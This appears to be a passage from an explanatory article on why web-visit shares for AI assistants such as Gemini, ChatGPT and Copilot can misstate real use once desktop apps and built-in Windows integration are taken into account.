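Suppose 1,000 visits to AI websites are divided as in May 2026, with 273 going to Gemini. If people move a fifth of those 273 visits to the Windows app, Gemini's website loses about 55 visits and its share falls from 27.3% to 23.1%. ChatGPT's share rises from 52.7% to 55.7%, although use of both assistants has not changed.

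The same problem already affected the figures for the year to May. ChatGPT and Claude had Windows apps throughout that year, while Gemini users on a PC had to use a browser. Some of the users ChatGPT appeared to lose may therefore have switched to its app, and the gap between ChatGPT and Gemini was probably wider than the web shares suggest. Gemini's side panel in Chrome complicates the comparison, because a question asked there may not count as a visit to Gemini's website.

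Website owners can also look for the app's users by counting clicks on links in Gemini's answers. Google Analytics, which measures website traffic, has had a category for AI assistants since May 2026. The category depends on the referrer, information about where the visitor came from. If a program opens a link without passing on the referrer, the visit looks as if the person typed the address. Google did not explain in its launch post how the Windows app opens links, so these counts could miss many of its users.

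### What Copilot's 2% says about being built into Windows

Copilot's share of web visits barely moved in a year when Gemini's tripled, even though Copilot came with Windows. Web visits are poor evidence of how much people use Copilot on their PCs, however, because someone who opens it from the taskbar or inside Word has little reason to visit its website. Copilot came well ahead of Gemini in Windows Central's September poll on proofreading, which shows that at least some groups of Windows users rely on it far more than its 2% web share would suggest.

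Building an AI assistant into Windows can also influence people's choices in ways that visits to AI websites do not measure. A study published by Mozilla in July 2026 found that Microsoft designs parts of Windows 10 and 11 to steer people towards particular browsers, and it examined how Copilot handles links inside its app. Mozilla has an interest in the subject because its Firefox browser competes with Microsoft's. If Copilot's links favour Microsoft's browser, the company could benefit from Copilot even when few people visit Copilot's website.

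Google has to persuade each Windows user to download Gemini and, often, to change a shortcut. Gemini's growth on the web suggests that many people will choose an assistant that did not come with their computer, but it does not show how many of them want it as a separate program. Google can judge this better than any traffic company because it can see which accounts sign in from the app.
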